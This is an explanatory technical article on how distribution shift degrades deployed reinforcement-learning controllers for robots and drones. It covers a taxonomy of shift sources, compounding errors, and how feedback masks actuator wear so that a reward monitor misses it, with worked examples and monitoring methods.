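# Distribution shift in deployed reinforcement learning: how performance degrades before the reward falls

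## A trained policy at work and the ways its world can change

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total. Engineers use RL to build controllers for machines such as walking robots and drones, and much of the training happens in a simulator. After deployment, conditions start to differ from those in training. Motors wear, someone knocks a camera, or the loads get heavier. A controller that acts on feedback corrects for many disturbances as it runs, so the score, which is the natural thing to monitor, can stay level for a long time after the machine has become easier to destabilize.

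### The loop and the frozen policy

A four-legged robot, for example, might carry parts across a factory floor at whatever speed its operator commands. The *state*, s, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the position of every joint, the grip of the floor and the condition of the motors. Sensors measure part of the state to produce an *observation*, o, and the *policy*, usually a neural network, maps that observation to an *action*, a. The robot then moves into a *next state*, s′, and a formula gives the step a *reward*, r, for instance for keeping to the commanded speed without wasting energy. The sensors produce the next observation from s′, and the loop repeats many times a second. An observation, the action that follows and the next observation make up a *transition*. A run of many steps from a fresh start to a finish is an *episode*,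 and the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less, is the *return*.

Motor wear changes how a robot responds to commands. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) model this by giving each joint a health h between 0 and 1 and multiplying the commanded action a by it, so the next state depends on h × a instead of a. At h = 0.6, a joint responds to a command of 10 as a healthy joint would to a command of 6. They point out that real wear is often gradual, and that the joint still moves but with weaker torque, poorer tracking and slower response. They also note that nobody can measure h directly while the robot is working.

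*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) models wear as a lower ceiling on torque. Its simulated four-legged robot has twelve motors, and the policy receives 48 numbers at each step and returns twelve, one for each motor. The researchers limited two motors at a time to between zero and half of their normal torque. For a policy trained only on healthy motors, the average return fell from 33.88 to 16.89, and the share of episodes without a fall dropped from 1.00 to 0.69. Damage that large is noticeable without a special monitor, but the long period of wear before it is harder to detect.

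A policy is *frozen* when its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, no longer change. One reason to freeze a policy is that it may not be able to explore safely while in use. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that starts to behave oddly with a passenger inside. The car cannot begin exploring new ways to drive, and someone needs to notice the problem quickly. Freezing also makes the data easier to interpret. With the policy fixed, the rewards are a random sequence, and if their statistics change, learning cannot be the cause. For this reason, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, froze 21 simulated agents before disturbing them.

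A frozen policy still responds to what it observes. If the weak leg lags, the lag appears in the next observation, and the same policy produces a different command. Zhang and colleagues go further and train a second network to estimate each joint's health from the last ten steps, which lets the frozen policy shift effort from the worn joints to the healthy ones.

### Five places where a shift can start

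Researchers use "distribution shift" loosely. Some mean that the robot follows different trajectories than before, others that it visits different states, others only that deployment differs from training. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tie the term to a single step of the loop. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product of five factors:

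p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

The bar means "given". The last two factors omit the observation because, once the state and action are known, it adds no information about where the robot goes next or what reward follows. A distribution shift is a change in this joint distribution while the policy parameters stay the same. It requires a change in at least one of five components, each of which generates one factor.

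The *initial-state distribution* describes how episodes begin. It shifts if staff start parking the robot on a ramp instead of on level ground. It covers only the state at reset. If a worn motor later makes the robot spend more of its day leaning to one side, the new mix of states is a consequence of the motor.

The *observation mechanism* turns states into observations, and a knocked camera or a slipped joint sensor changes it.

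The *policy implementation* is the way hardware and software execute the trained policy. It can change when an update replaces the network with a compressed copy that stores its numbers in fewer bits. In *Predict Before You Deploy*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compressed one robot policy to three bits in two ways that differed only in how many of the network's weights shared a scaling factor. One copy succeeded in 97.40% of simulated tasks and the other in 20.05%. The policy was developed from a video-generating network rather than through RL, but the step from network to hardware is the same. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) adds that the rounding errors of a two-bit policy can steer a robot into states where those errors matter more.

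The *transition dynamics* govern how the world responds to an action. The worn motor changes these dynamics, even though the fault affects what the robot does, because *a* stands for the command as it leaves the policy. Whatever happens to the command afterwards is part of the world's response. A wet floor or a heavier load changes the dynamics too.

The *reward mechanism* assigns the score. It shifts when an operator raises the penalty for energy use, and Greenberg and Mannor test a changed control cost of this kind. It also shifts when the instrument that computes the score goes wrong.

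Intuition can misclassify real faults. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) lists what happens to a robot arm in service: the light changes, people swap objects, a camera gets bumped, and the gripper pads wear. The bumped camera changes the observation mechanism, and the worn pads change the transition dynamics. Swapped objects alter the scene at reset, so they are an initial-state shift. Lighting is harder to classify because Wibowo and colleagues count the scene's appearance as part of the state. A lamp that is dimmer from the start of the episode is therefore an initial-state shift, while a lamp that moves during the episode changes the dynamics.

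A claim that a policy is robust to noise means little unless it specifies which component the noise affects. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse published results for a policy that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the return by 84% when added to the observations and by 34% when added to the actions. This does not show that sensors matter more than motors, because equal noise may not be an equally strong disturbance in the two places.

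Data can change without a shift. Obstacles that move one square per step under a fixed rule constantly produce new observations, but only a change in the rule counts as a shift. A real shift can also leave some of the data unchanged. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. The camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 in both cases, so counting these observations would not reveal the shift, even though every one of them is now wrong. The agent's own movements can reveal the fault because they appear mirrored. Inferring from data which component changed is, in general, an open problem.

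The timing of the change also matters. Wibowo and colleagues separate a change between training and deployment, which they call the out-of-distribution regime, from a change during operation, which they call non-stationary. The factory robot may well face both, because its real motors never quite matched the simulated ones and then wear over the following months. A monitor whose baseline comes from the first healthy weeks of operation cannot detect the original mismatch, because the baseline already includes it. Comparing against training data can reveal the mismatch, but the monitor may then keep flagging a harmless difference for as long as the robot runs. When Wibowo and colleagues tested changes during operation, on a small simulated grid, they let the agents keep learning, which is a way to recover that a frozen policy does not have.

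### What can have degraded if the reward has not fallen

Hafez and colleagues use the phrase "silent degradation" for damage that a reward monitor misses. The phrase covers three situations that need different remedies.

(a) *The stability margin has shrunk while performance holds.* The stability margin is how much further the system can change before the loop becomes unstable. In the torque-ceiling model of wear, if ordinary walking never takes more than half of a new motor's maximum torque, a motor that has lost 30% of that maximum moves exactly as a new one does. The reward therefore stays the same until the robot stumbles and needs the lost torque.

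van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, measured the effect on a pendulum that a moving cart keeps upright. They multiplied the torque that tips the pendulum over and left the rest of the system alone. Doubling it barely moved the average angle error, from 0.0024 to 0.0028 radians. At two and a half times the error reached 0.0103, still without a fall. At three times, the pendulum fell in 98% of the runs. Their simulated drone could hover with 80% of one rotor's thrust gone, but with the same damage it lost control on every attempt at a figure-eight. In real flights, a drone that had lost 14.5% of one rotor's thrust still followed the figure-eight. At 21.5%, three of five flights crashed and the other two climbed away out of control. These are classical controllers, designed from equations and not learned, so the experiments prove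 that feedback can hold performance steady on a shrinking margin. They do not tell us how often a learned policy does so.

(b) *True performance has fallen, but the recorded reward does not measure it.* Suppose the factory robot's reward depends on its own estimate of its speed, and the estimate starts to read 10% high. The policy holds the estimate at the commanded 1.0 metres per second, so the robot really walks at about 0.91 while the log records the full reward. Or the reward may be accurate but leave out something that people care about, such as the state of the cargo. In results from You and colleagues for robots with weak motors, a network trained with weak motors earned a higher return than one trained on healthy motors (19.98 against 16.89) and fell less often, but it kept to the commanded speed less well (an error of 0.324 against 0.205). This compares two policies rather than one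 policy over time, but an operator who cared about speed and relied on the return would have chosen the network that was worse at keeping to it.

(c) *Expected reward has fallen, but noise still hides the fall.* Rewards vary from step to step even when nothing is wrong. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a signal whose average moves by a tenth of its standard deviation at sample 500, and the change is not visible in the plot. The standard error of an average of n independent samples is the standard deviation divided by √n, so a shift of that size takes 400 samples to reach twice the standard error. A fall in reward is harder still to detect because rewards are not independent. Greenberg and Mannor found that HalfCheetah's rewards stay correlated for hundreds of steps and that their variance changes during an episode.

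More data, or a better statistical test on the same data, will eventually resolve (c). Neither helps with (a), where the expected reward has not changed, or with (b), where the log records the wrong quantity. When a reward monitor raises no alarm after a disturbance, as often happened in the trials of Hafez and colleagues, the lack of an alarm alone does not distinguish (a) from (c). A single worn motor can also pass through several of these conditions before it fails.

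### A timeline for alarms

The diagram below follows the worn motor, with invented dates.

```
    shift onset         alarm       visible reward drop        failure
       day 0           day 10             day 24               day 30
---------+----------------+------------------+--------------------+----->
         |<--- delay ---->|<-- lead time --->|
                          |<------------- lead time ------------->|
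```

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of the shift to the alarm, which is ten days in this example. *Lead time* is the time from the alarm to the event it warns of, which is fourteen days for the visible drop in reward and twenty for the failure. A short delay does not guarantee a useful lead time, because a motor that seizes within a second leaves almost none, however good the monitor. A slow decline can leave weeks even after a late alarm. A failure can also occur without an earlier drop in reward, as the hovering drone suggests, and if the alarm comes after the event, the lead time is negative. Greenberg and Mannor put the time available at tens of episodes for many changes and less than one episode for critical failures, while training may take millions of episodes.

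The theory behind these terms assumes a single moment of change. Gradual wear has no such moment, so whoever measures the delay has to choose one, such as the day h first falls below 0.95. The theory also requires that the decision to sound the alarm at a given step depend only on data up to that step. Studies often average the delay only over runs in which the monitor had not sounded before the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) calls this measure the conditional average detection delay.

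The *false alarm rate* is how often a monitor raises an alarm within a stated period when nothing has changed. Papers measure this differently, which matters when comparing their results. Xie and colleagues count false alarms per sample, Greenberg and Mannor limit the chance of one over a set number of episodes, and Jadhav and colleagues use the share of successful episodes in which the alarm sounds, with a target of one in ten. A lower rate generally means a longer delay in detecting a real change. In an example plotted by Xie and colleagues, one threshold detected the change 60 samples after it occurred, but a threshold half as high would have raised a false alarm at sample 112, long before the change.

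A *sliding window* is a fixed number of the most recent steps, over which a monitor computes its signal. Hafez and colleagues use a 300-step window and move it forward 50 steps at a time, so consecutive readings share 250 steps. A longer window gives a steadier signal but adds to the detection delay, because it mixes healthy and faulty data for longer after a shift.

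## What a shift does inside a closed loop

A policy's actions help determine its later inputs, so one error can lead to others. A classifier that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because misreading one picture doesn't affect the next. If the factory robot puts a foot down slightly too far out, its next observation comes from a body that is leaning. The policy must then choose an action for a posture that may have been rare in training, and a poor choice leads to an even more unusual posture.

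### Errors that change the next input

The *state-visitation distribution* describes how often a policy meets each state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d(π, t) for the distribution of states at step t when the policy π has chosen all the earlier actions. Averaging over an episode of T steps gives the visitation distribution:

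d(π) = [d(π, 1) + d(π, 2) + … + d(π, T)] / T

The distribution of states the policy visits, d(π), depends on both the policy and its environment. Training changes d(π) by changing π. After deployment π is frozen, but a worn motor can still cause a *state-visitation shift*, in which the policy spends its time in a different mix of states from the one it trained on.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm unfamiliar states can do in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. Suppose the program picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The chance that the program departs from the expert at some point in T steps is at most Tε. After that it may be in states the expert never demonstrated, and in the worst case every remaining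 step goes wrong, for a total loss of up to T. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the loss.

Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula from a problem in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes can then reach

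T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε)

The formula fits a sequence with two possible values, in which one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip happens to put things right. With ε = 0.001, it gives these results:

| Steps (T) | Mistakes on independent inputs (Tε) | Mistakes when the program receives its own outputs | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
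| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

A test on correct inputs would report the same error rate, one in a thousand, for all three rows.

The loss grows only in proportion to T if mistakes are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 5, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the extra loss is at most 5. However, the bound requires ε to be the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits. A copy that is accurate only in the expert's states may fail to recover from a slip that the expert could easily correct. Their training method, DAgger, addresses this by running the copy, asking the expert what to do in the states the copy reaches, and retraining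 on the enlarged data.

A policy that learns by trial and error already trains on states its own actions produce, but a shift after deployment can take that advantage away. If wear pushes the robot into postures that were rare in training, the policy may make errors there much more often than its training record suggests. The theorems are worst-case results about imitation learning, so they show how a small fault could grow but do not predict how quickly a particular robot will get worse.

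For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the worst case is more severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that is stable both on its own and under feedback. It also supports an earlier finding that the problem comes less from unstable dynamics than from feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. Expert data with good coverage avoided the problem even when the dynamics were unstable. The worst case is milder for discrete actions, such as choosing left or right. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing only the training loss may remove the extra error on longer tasks in that setting.

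### Three responses to a shift

The loop may *absorb* a shift, so that performance stays near its old level. It may *settle into a worse regime*, in which the machine works steadily but less well. Or it may *diverge*, with errors compounding until the machine falls or crashes.

A toy model can produce all three. Let e be how far the robot leans to one side. Left alone, the lean grows by 20% at each step. The controller removes 70% of the current lean, but its motors can never remove more than 1 unit per step:

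next e = 1.2e − (0.7e or 1, whichever is smaller)

The loop absorbs a lean of 1, which shrinks to 0.5, then to 0.25, and so on. If a steady wind adds 0.5 at every step, the lean settles at 1. The tipping point is a lean of 5, where the strongest available correction just cancels the growth. A lean of 6 grows to 6.2, then to 6.44, and so on until the robot falls over.

Suppose wear halves the maximum correction to 0.5, which lowers the tipping point to 2.5. The wind that the robot used to withstand now topples it. But the change doesn't show in calm operation, because a lean of 0.5 still needs a correction of only 0.35 and dies away exactly as before.

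van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, observed both absorption and divergence in real drones with damaged propeller blades. At 10% damage, an autonomous drone flew almost the same path as an undamaged one. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it did so consistently, climbing away while its rotor speeds oscillated. The damage weakens the propeller, but it also causes vibrations that contaminate the sensor readings from which the controller computes its next command. Filters remove some of the vibration but add delay, which can itself destabilise the loop. A similar drone whose controller relied less on its accelerometers could hover at 55% damage, although the researchers tested that one only in hover.

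Both drones had conventional controllers. For learned policies, Hafez and colleagues report that their simulated runners partly compensated for moderate observation noise. The robots with weak motors that You and colleagues simulated are closer to the middle case, because they received much less reward but usually stayed upright.

An average over a whole log cannot show whether a loop has settled or is still getting worse. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three imaginary agents in steadily worsening conditions. All three have an average return of 10, but one stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and finishes lowest. The paper recommends plotting performance over time and forecasting how it will change.

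### What decides the response

The harm from a shift grows with its severity, but not proportionally. In the toy model, the machine recovers from a lean of 4 but falls from a lean of 6. The motors' limit sets the boundary between the two outcomes, and the task determines how often the machine comes near that boundary. This is why the drone with 15% damage failed only in demanding flight.

The speed of a disturbance matters because the loop needs time to respond. A sudden shove of 6 units topples the toy robot, but the same 6 units spread over twelve steps never push the lean above 1. Motor wear is permanent, so it keeps bringing the tipping point closer, however slowly the motors weaken.

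Measurements of the effect of a shift's speed are harder to find. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of RL methods built to withstand shifts, includes a motor that is 20% weaker than normal throughout an episode, one that weakens by 20% over 1,000 steps, and one whose strength rises and falls every 500 steps. Its score for changed dynamics averages over these and other cases, so it does not isolate the effect of speed.

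Delay can turn a helpful correction into a harmful one, because the robot has moved by the time the command arrives. In one test, a simulated hopping robot lost about two-thirds of its score with delays of one or two control steps (8 milliseconds each). The robot has to balance as it hops, so a late action can make it fall rather than just slow it down.

A policy's memory also affects how it responds to a shift. From a single observation, a policy cannot distinguish a leaning robot from an upright one with a tilted sensor. With a record of recent commands and observations, it can compare how the robot moved with how it should have moved, and adjust its behaviour without changing its parameters. Among the methods trained by interacting with a simulator, ATLA-SA-PPO, which has a 100-step memory, scored best on disturbed observations and actions. However, it also trained against an adversary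 that tampered with its observations, and it trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, a standard RL method. Its score is therefore consistent with a benefit from memory but does not prove one.

### One grid, five shifts

Wibowo and colleagues built a small world in which they could change one component of the loop at a time. An agent moves around a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal, and observes only the cells near it. They compared three standard methods. DQN estimates the value of each action from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy using fresh experience. Each run lasted 400 episodes. The researchers introduced a shift after episode 250 and let the agents keep learning. They ran each combination of method and shift five times.

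The table gives average success rates. Each pair shows the lowest rate after the shift, then the rate at the end.

| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before the shift | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Observation: the view moves by one cell along both axes | 0.17 → 0.61 | 0.33 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.90 |
| Dynamics: the obstacles start to move | 0.66 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
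| Initial state: the agent starts on the right, not at the bottom | 0.29 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.81 | 0.33 → 0.62 |
| Implementation: the software rounds the numbers used to choose actions | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| Reward: moving costs more, and collisions and the goal count for less | 0.46 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.50 → 0.62 |

Which method performs best depends on the shift. DQN performed best before the shifts and recovered almost completely after the obstacles began to move, but it finished last after the view moved and after the starting position changed. PPO finished first when the view moved and last when the obstacles did. A2C performed best from the new starting position. Anyone who had tested only one of these shifts would have chosen a method that did worse under another.

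PPO's success rate ended higher than it was before the view was displaced because PPO was still improving when the shift came, but its average over the whole run was lower than without a shift. Several of the gaps between methods are small compared with the wide variation between runs. Each success rate is also a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02, and the drop after the first shifted episode is a poor measure of the shift's immediate harm. DQN's rate fell by the full 0.02 with the new starting position, which means all five runs failed that first episode.

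A frozen policy could not have recovered by learning. For the same reason, the new reward formula would not have changed its actions or its success rate.

A shift can also change how policies rank, even when they stay frozen. Wibowo and colleagues compared two methods that learn from camera images, PIE-G and SGQN, on a simulated robot hand. In training, PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time and SGQN about 89%, rates the researchers estimated from plotted curves. Under a severe change of colours, PIE-G fell to 60% and SGQN to 32%. Under a severe change of camera position, PIE-G fell to 16% and SGQN to 51%.

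### Frozen policies under 273 disturbances

Chen and colleagues tested frozen policies on a much larger scale, in 273 disturbance settings. Their library contains six standard methods and 17 robust ones, such as varying the simulator's physics during training or training the policy against an adversary. The broadest comparison covered 14 of the robust methods and all six standard ones in 220 settings, grouped into four levels of severity. For several of the robots, gravity differed from normal by 10% at the mildest level and by 40% at the most severe. The researchers scored performance on a scale where 0 usually matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert or similar reference.

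As the shift went from mildest to most severe, the scores of both robust and standard methods fell, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. Part of that lead came from the base methods that the robust methods build on. One family of robust methods, which learns to generate plausible futures and trains on them, beat the average standard method by 9.8 points but its own base method by only 2.5 (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9).

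A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it performed best. DR-SAC, which varies the physics during training, led on changed dynamics, as intended, but also on delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which targets disturbed observations, also led on disturbed actions. Among methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, the best performer varied with the source of the shift.

Chen and colleagues then combined disturbances, using the strongest method that trained by interaction and the strongest that trained on recorded data. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most for both the hopping robot and a robot arm that pushes an object. The second most harmful change was delay for the hopper and moving the goal for the arm, which lowered the arm's score by a quarter. With all the disturbances applied together, both methods fell below half their normal score, a larger drop than any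 single disturbance caused.

That ranking of causes depends on the sizes of the shifts the researchers chose. They multiplied the mass of the arm's links by factors from 0.03 to 32, a far more drastic change than adding noise equal to an eighth of each sensor's normal variation. Changed dynamics may therefore not always be the greatest danger.

The amount of change in the data doesn't predict how much performance will fall, either. Chen and colleagues also tested a two-armed robot policy that had learned from demonstrations. Their strongest blur altered the camera images by 13% and cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

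A policy that is robust to one kind of shift may therefore not be robust to another, or even to a larger shift of the same kind. A factory that has tested its robot with weak motors still has to test it with a slipped joint sensor, and with both at once. The choice of measure also matters. In a drawer-opening test under altered friction, mass and delay, two policies each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but one stayed within its limit for joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

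## How feedback hides a fault

Suppose one of the factory robot's motors wears until it delivers 20% less torque than the policy commands. The robot slows a little, the policy responds with a larger command, and the speed returns almost to normal. Someone watching the speed would see a brief dip, or nothing if the wear were gradual. Engineers call this *masking*, because the controller hides the fault's effects by compensating for it.

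The compensation uses up torque that the motor would need to recover from a stumble. As the wear continues, the commands keep rising. Eventually the motor may *saturate*, which means it is at its maximum output and a larger command has no effect. Or the loop may become unstable, because the weakened corrections no longer reduce errors faster than they grow. In both cases, the speed can go wrong quickly after looking normal for months.

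### A known problem in fault diagnosis

Feedback also masks faults in systems without learned policies. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, lists the detection of faults in closed loops among the requirements for advanced monitoring. He notes that the simplest monitors, which raise an alarm when a measurement leaves its permitted range, react only to a large sudden fault or to a gradual one that has been growing for a long time. Esna Ashari and Feron (2018), in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, explain that faults are harder to detect in closed loops because feedback generally weakens their effect on the system.

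In *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013) showed how feedback can hide a fault in a simulated hovercraft that steers with two fans. They recorded the fan commands while a healthy hovercraft followed five waypoints, then replayed those commands with the left fan's thrust reduced by 20%. The hovercraft missed its waypoints, and something was clearly wrong after the second one. When they switched the controller back on with the same fault, the hovercraft followed the waypoints. They list wasted fuel, late detection and possible loss of control among the harms of masking a fault this way.

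Some engineers design controllers to hide faults. *Viability under Degraded Control Authority* (El-Kebir, Berlin and colleagues, 2023) uses a machine's motion to estimate how an actuator distorts its commands, then changes the commands to cancel the distortion. If the actuator delivers 80% of each command, the software sends 1.25 times the intended command. This works only while the larger command stays within the actuator's range. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) applies the idea to drones and extends it to sensors. It estimates a sensor's fault and subtracts it from the reading before the controller uses it. If the estimates converge on the true faults, the effects disappear from the loop. The drone's performance then doesn't reveal the fault, but the estimate measures it directly, so an operator who logs the estimate has a better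 warning than the reward could provide.

### A fifth of the actuator for a tenth of the reward

A small example makes the cost of masking exact. Let x be the machine's deviation from where it should be, u the command and w random noise with a variance of 1. The *actuator effectiveness* e is the fraction of each command that the actuator delivers. At each step,

next x = 1.2x + e·u + w, with u = −1.1x

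Left alone, a deviation grows by 20% per step. The reward is −x², so the best possible reward is zero. Substituting the command into the first equation gives

next x = p·x + w, where p = 1.2 − 1.1e

The closed-loop coefficient p is the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later. It is also the lag-1 autocorrelation of x, which some monitors track.

The noise is independent of x, so if V is the variance of x, the next variance is p²V + 1. Once the system settles, the variance stays the same from step to step. Then V = p²V + 1, which gives

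V = 1 / (1 − p²)

The average of x is zero, so the average reward is −V. The table shows what happens as the actuator wears out while the controller stays frozen.

| Effectiveness (e) | Closed-loop coefficient (p) | Variance of x | Average squared command (u²) | Average squared force delivered (e·u)² | Further loss of e before instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
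| 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 2.37 | 2.86 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 4.11 | 4.98 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 25.3 | 30.6 | 1.22 | 0.02 |

Losing the first fifth of the actuator's effectiveness makes the average reward only 10% worse but removes about a quarter of the stability margin. By e = 0.6, half the margin is gone and the reward is 40% worse. As e falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the variance grows sixfold. At e = 0.18, p reaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

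The early losses reduce the reward very little because the variance depends on p², which stays small while p is small. When p rises from 0.10 to 0.32, p² rises only from 0.01 to 0.10. The reward becomes sensitive to wear when p is already close to 1 and little margin is left.

Engineers can also start from the performance they need and work out how much actuator wear a control loop can tolerate. *Quantifying Maximum Actuator Degradation for a Given H₂/H∞ Performance* (2024) does this for linear systems by choosing the controller that tolerates the most degradation while still meeting the required performance. In the example above, suppose a variance of up to 2 is acceptable. The controller u = −1.1x stays within that limit until the actuator has lost 55% of its effectiveness, and a stronger controller, u = −1.9x, does so until the loss reaches 74%.

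The stronger controller also makes the reward a misleading guide to wear. It overcorrects on a healthy actuator, and the variance is 1.96. Wear weakens the overcorrection, so the variance falls, reaching 1.00 when e is 0.63. It returns to 1.96 only when e is down to 0.26. The reward would therefore improve while the actuator lost more than a third of its strength, and would not drop below its original level until the actuator had lost nearly three-quarters.

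### When effort rises before the error

In the table, the size of the commands gives no earlier warning than the reward, even though compensation takes effort. The controller always sends −1.1 times the deviation, so the average squared command is always 1.21 times the average squared deviation. Both rise by 10% when e falls to 0.8.

Effort can rise without a lasting error if the controller responds to past errors. A *proportional-integral* (PI) controller, a standard design in industry, adds a correction for the current error to one for the accumulated error. As long as the machine is off target on average, the accumulated error keeps growing and the command grows with it, so the command settles only when the average error is zero.

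Suppose a steady load pushes x up by 5 at every step. The controller u = −1.1x has no memory, so x settles at an average of 5/(1 − p). That is 5.6 with a healthy actuator and 7.4 at e = 0.8, so the fault shows clearly in the reward. A well-tuned PI controller holds the average at zero with or without the fault, but to offset the load its average command must have size 5/e. This rises from 5 to 6.25 at e = 0.8 and to 8.3 at e = 0.6. If the actuator accepts commands no larger than 10, it reaches its limit at e = 0.5, or sooner in practice because it also needs some reserve for the noise. Past that limit, the controller can't offset the load and x grows without bound. The fault would be visible in a log of u from the beginning, but almost invisible in a log of x until the actuator reached its limit.

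This is a good reason to record commands separately from results. *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* (Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2020) studies how sudden and gradual disturbances appear in a loop with PI control and its variants. It suggests that separately charting what the controller adjusts and what it is meant to hold steady may make it easier to understand how a disturbance and the controller affect the process.

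Effort alone is ambiguous, because a heavier load or a headwind also raises it. Comparing effort with response helps. On a real hovercraft, Sconyers and colleagues reduced the left fan's thrust by 0%, 30%, 50% and 70%, with three runs at each level. They compared the craft's actual turn rate with the rate expected from the commands to the two fans, and used the results to work out how to estimate the lost thrust from that comparison.

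### Monitoring effort and error together

Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, look for a change in the relation between effort and error. They extend earlier work on aircraft by Marzat and colleagues, who showed in *Control-based fault detection and isolation for autonomous aircraft* that a monitor can use the goals of the control loop itself to reveal faults. The newer method needs only signals that the loop already produces, and it reduces each time window k to two numbers:

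E(k) = the integral of u² over the window (control effort)

J(k) = the integral of |error| over the window (tracking error)

The error is the difference between the commanded and measured output. Baldo and colleagues also tried squared and time-weighted errors. Plain absolute error was the most selective. It was 131 times as sensitive to the size of a drift as to growing noise, compared with 58 times for squared error.

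The next step is to run the healthy system and plot J against E. Windows with demanding commands have more of both, so the points lie along a rising line. Their 100-second healthy simulation gave

J = 0.175 + 0.0000126E

and the line explained about 92% of the variation in J. During operation, the monitor computes a *residual*, which is the measured J minus the J that the line predicts from the measured E. For example, a healthy window with E = 10,000 should have J = 0.301. If a fault raises E to 12,000 while the controller holds J at 0.301, the line predicts 0.326 and the residual is −0.025. The typical scatter around the line was 0.0106, so this window is more than twice as far from the line as usual, although its tracking error is perfectly normal.

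Three standard tests then check whether the residuals have changed. A Shewhart test flags any window that is too far from the line. CUSUM adds up small deviations, so it can detect a weak but persistent shift. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) adds up evidence until it is strong enough to choose between "changed" and "healthy". Baldo and colleagues treat the event as a passing disturbance if the residual returns to normal and as a drift if it does not. By that rule, a permanently heavier load would look like a fault even in an undamaged machine.

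They tested the method on a simulated PI loop by adding a slowly growing offset to the measured output. In one run the offset grew to 10, more than five times the largest commanded value. The tracking error barely changed, while the control signal rose steadily. With a maximum offset of 1, CUSUM detected the drift at about 40 seconds, and the paper gives both 35 and 60 seconds for SPRT. With a maximum of 3, both tests detected it promptly. Neither raised an alarm on healthy data. These are individual runs on a simple linear system, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would miss a drift or raise a false alarm.

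Effort is a later warning for some faults than for others, because the controller can only make the *measured* output follow the command. If the offset comes from a drifting sensor, the low tracking error is wrong, as it was for the robot that overestimated its own speed. By the time such a fault shows up in the effort, true performance has already fallen.

An offset is also different from a weak actuator. In the simulations, drift moved the line up or down but barely changed its slope. A weak actuator would probably tilt the line, though Baldo and colleagues did not simulate one. At e = 0.8, commands would have to be 1.25 times as large to keep the same tracking. This would multiply E by about 1.56 in every window, so the windows with the most effort would move the furthest.

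### Why a steady loop defeats the monitor

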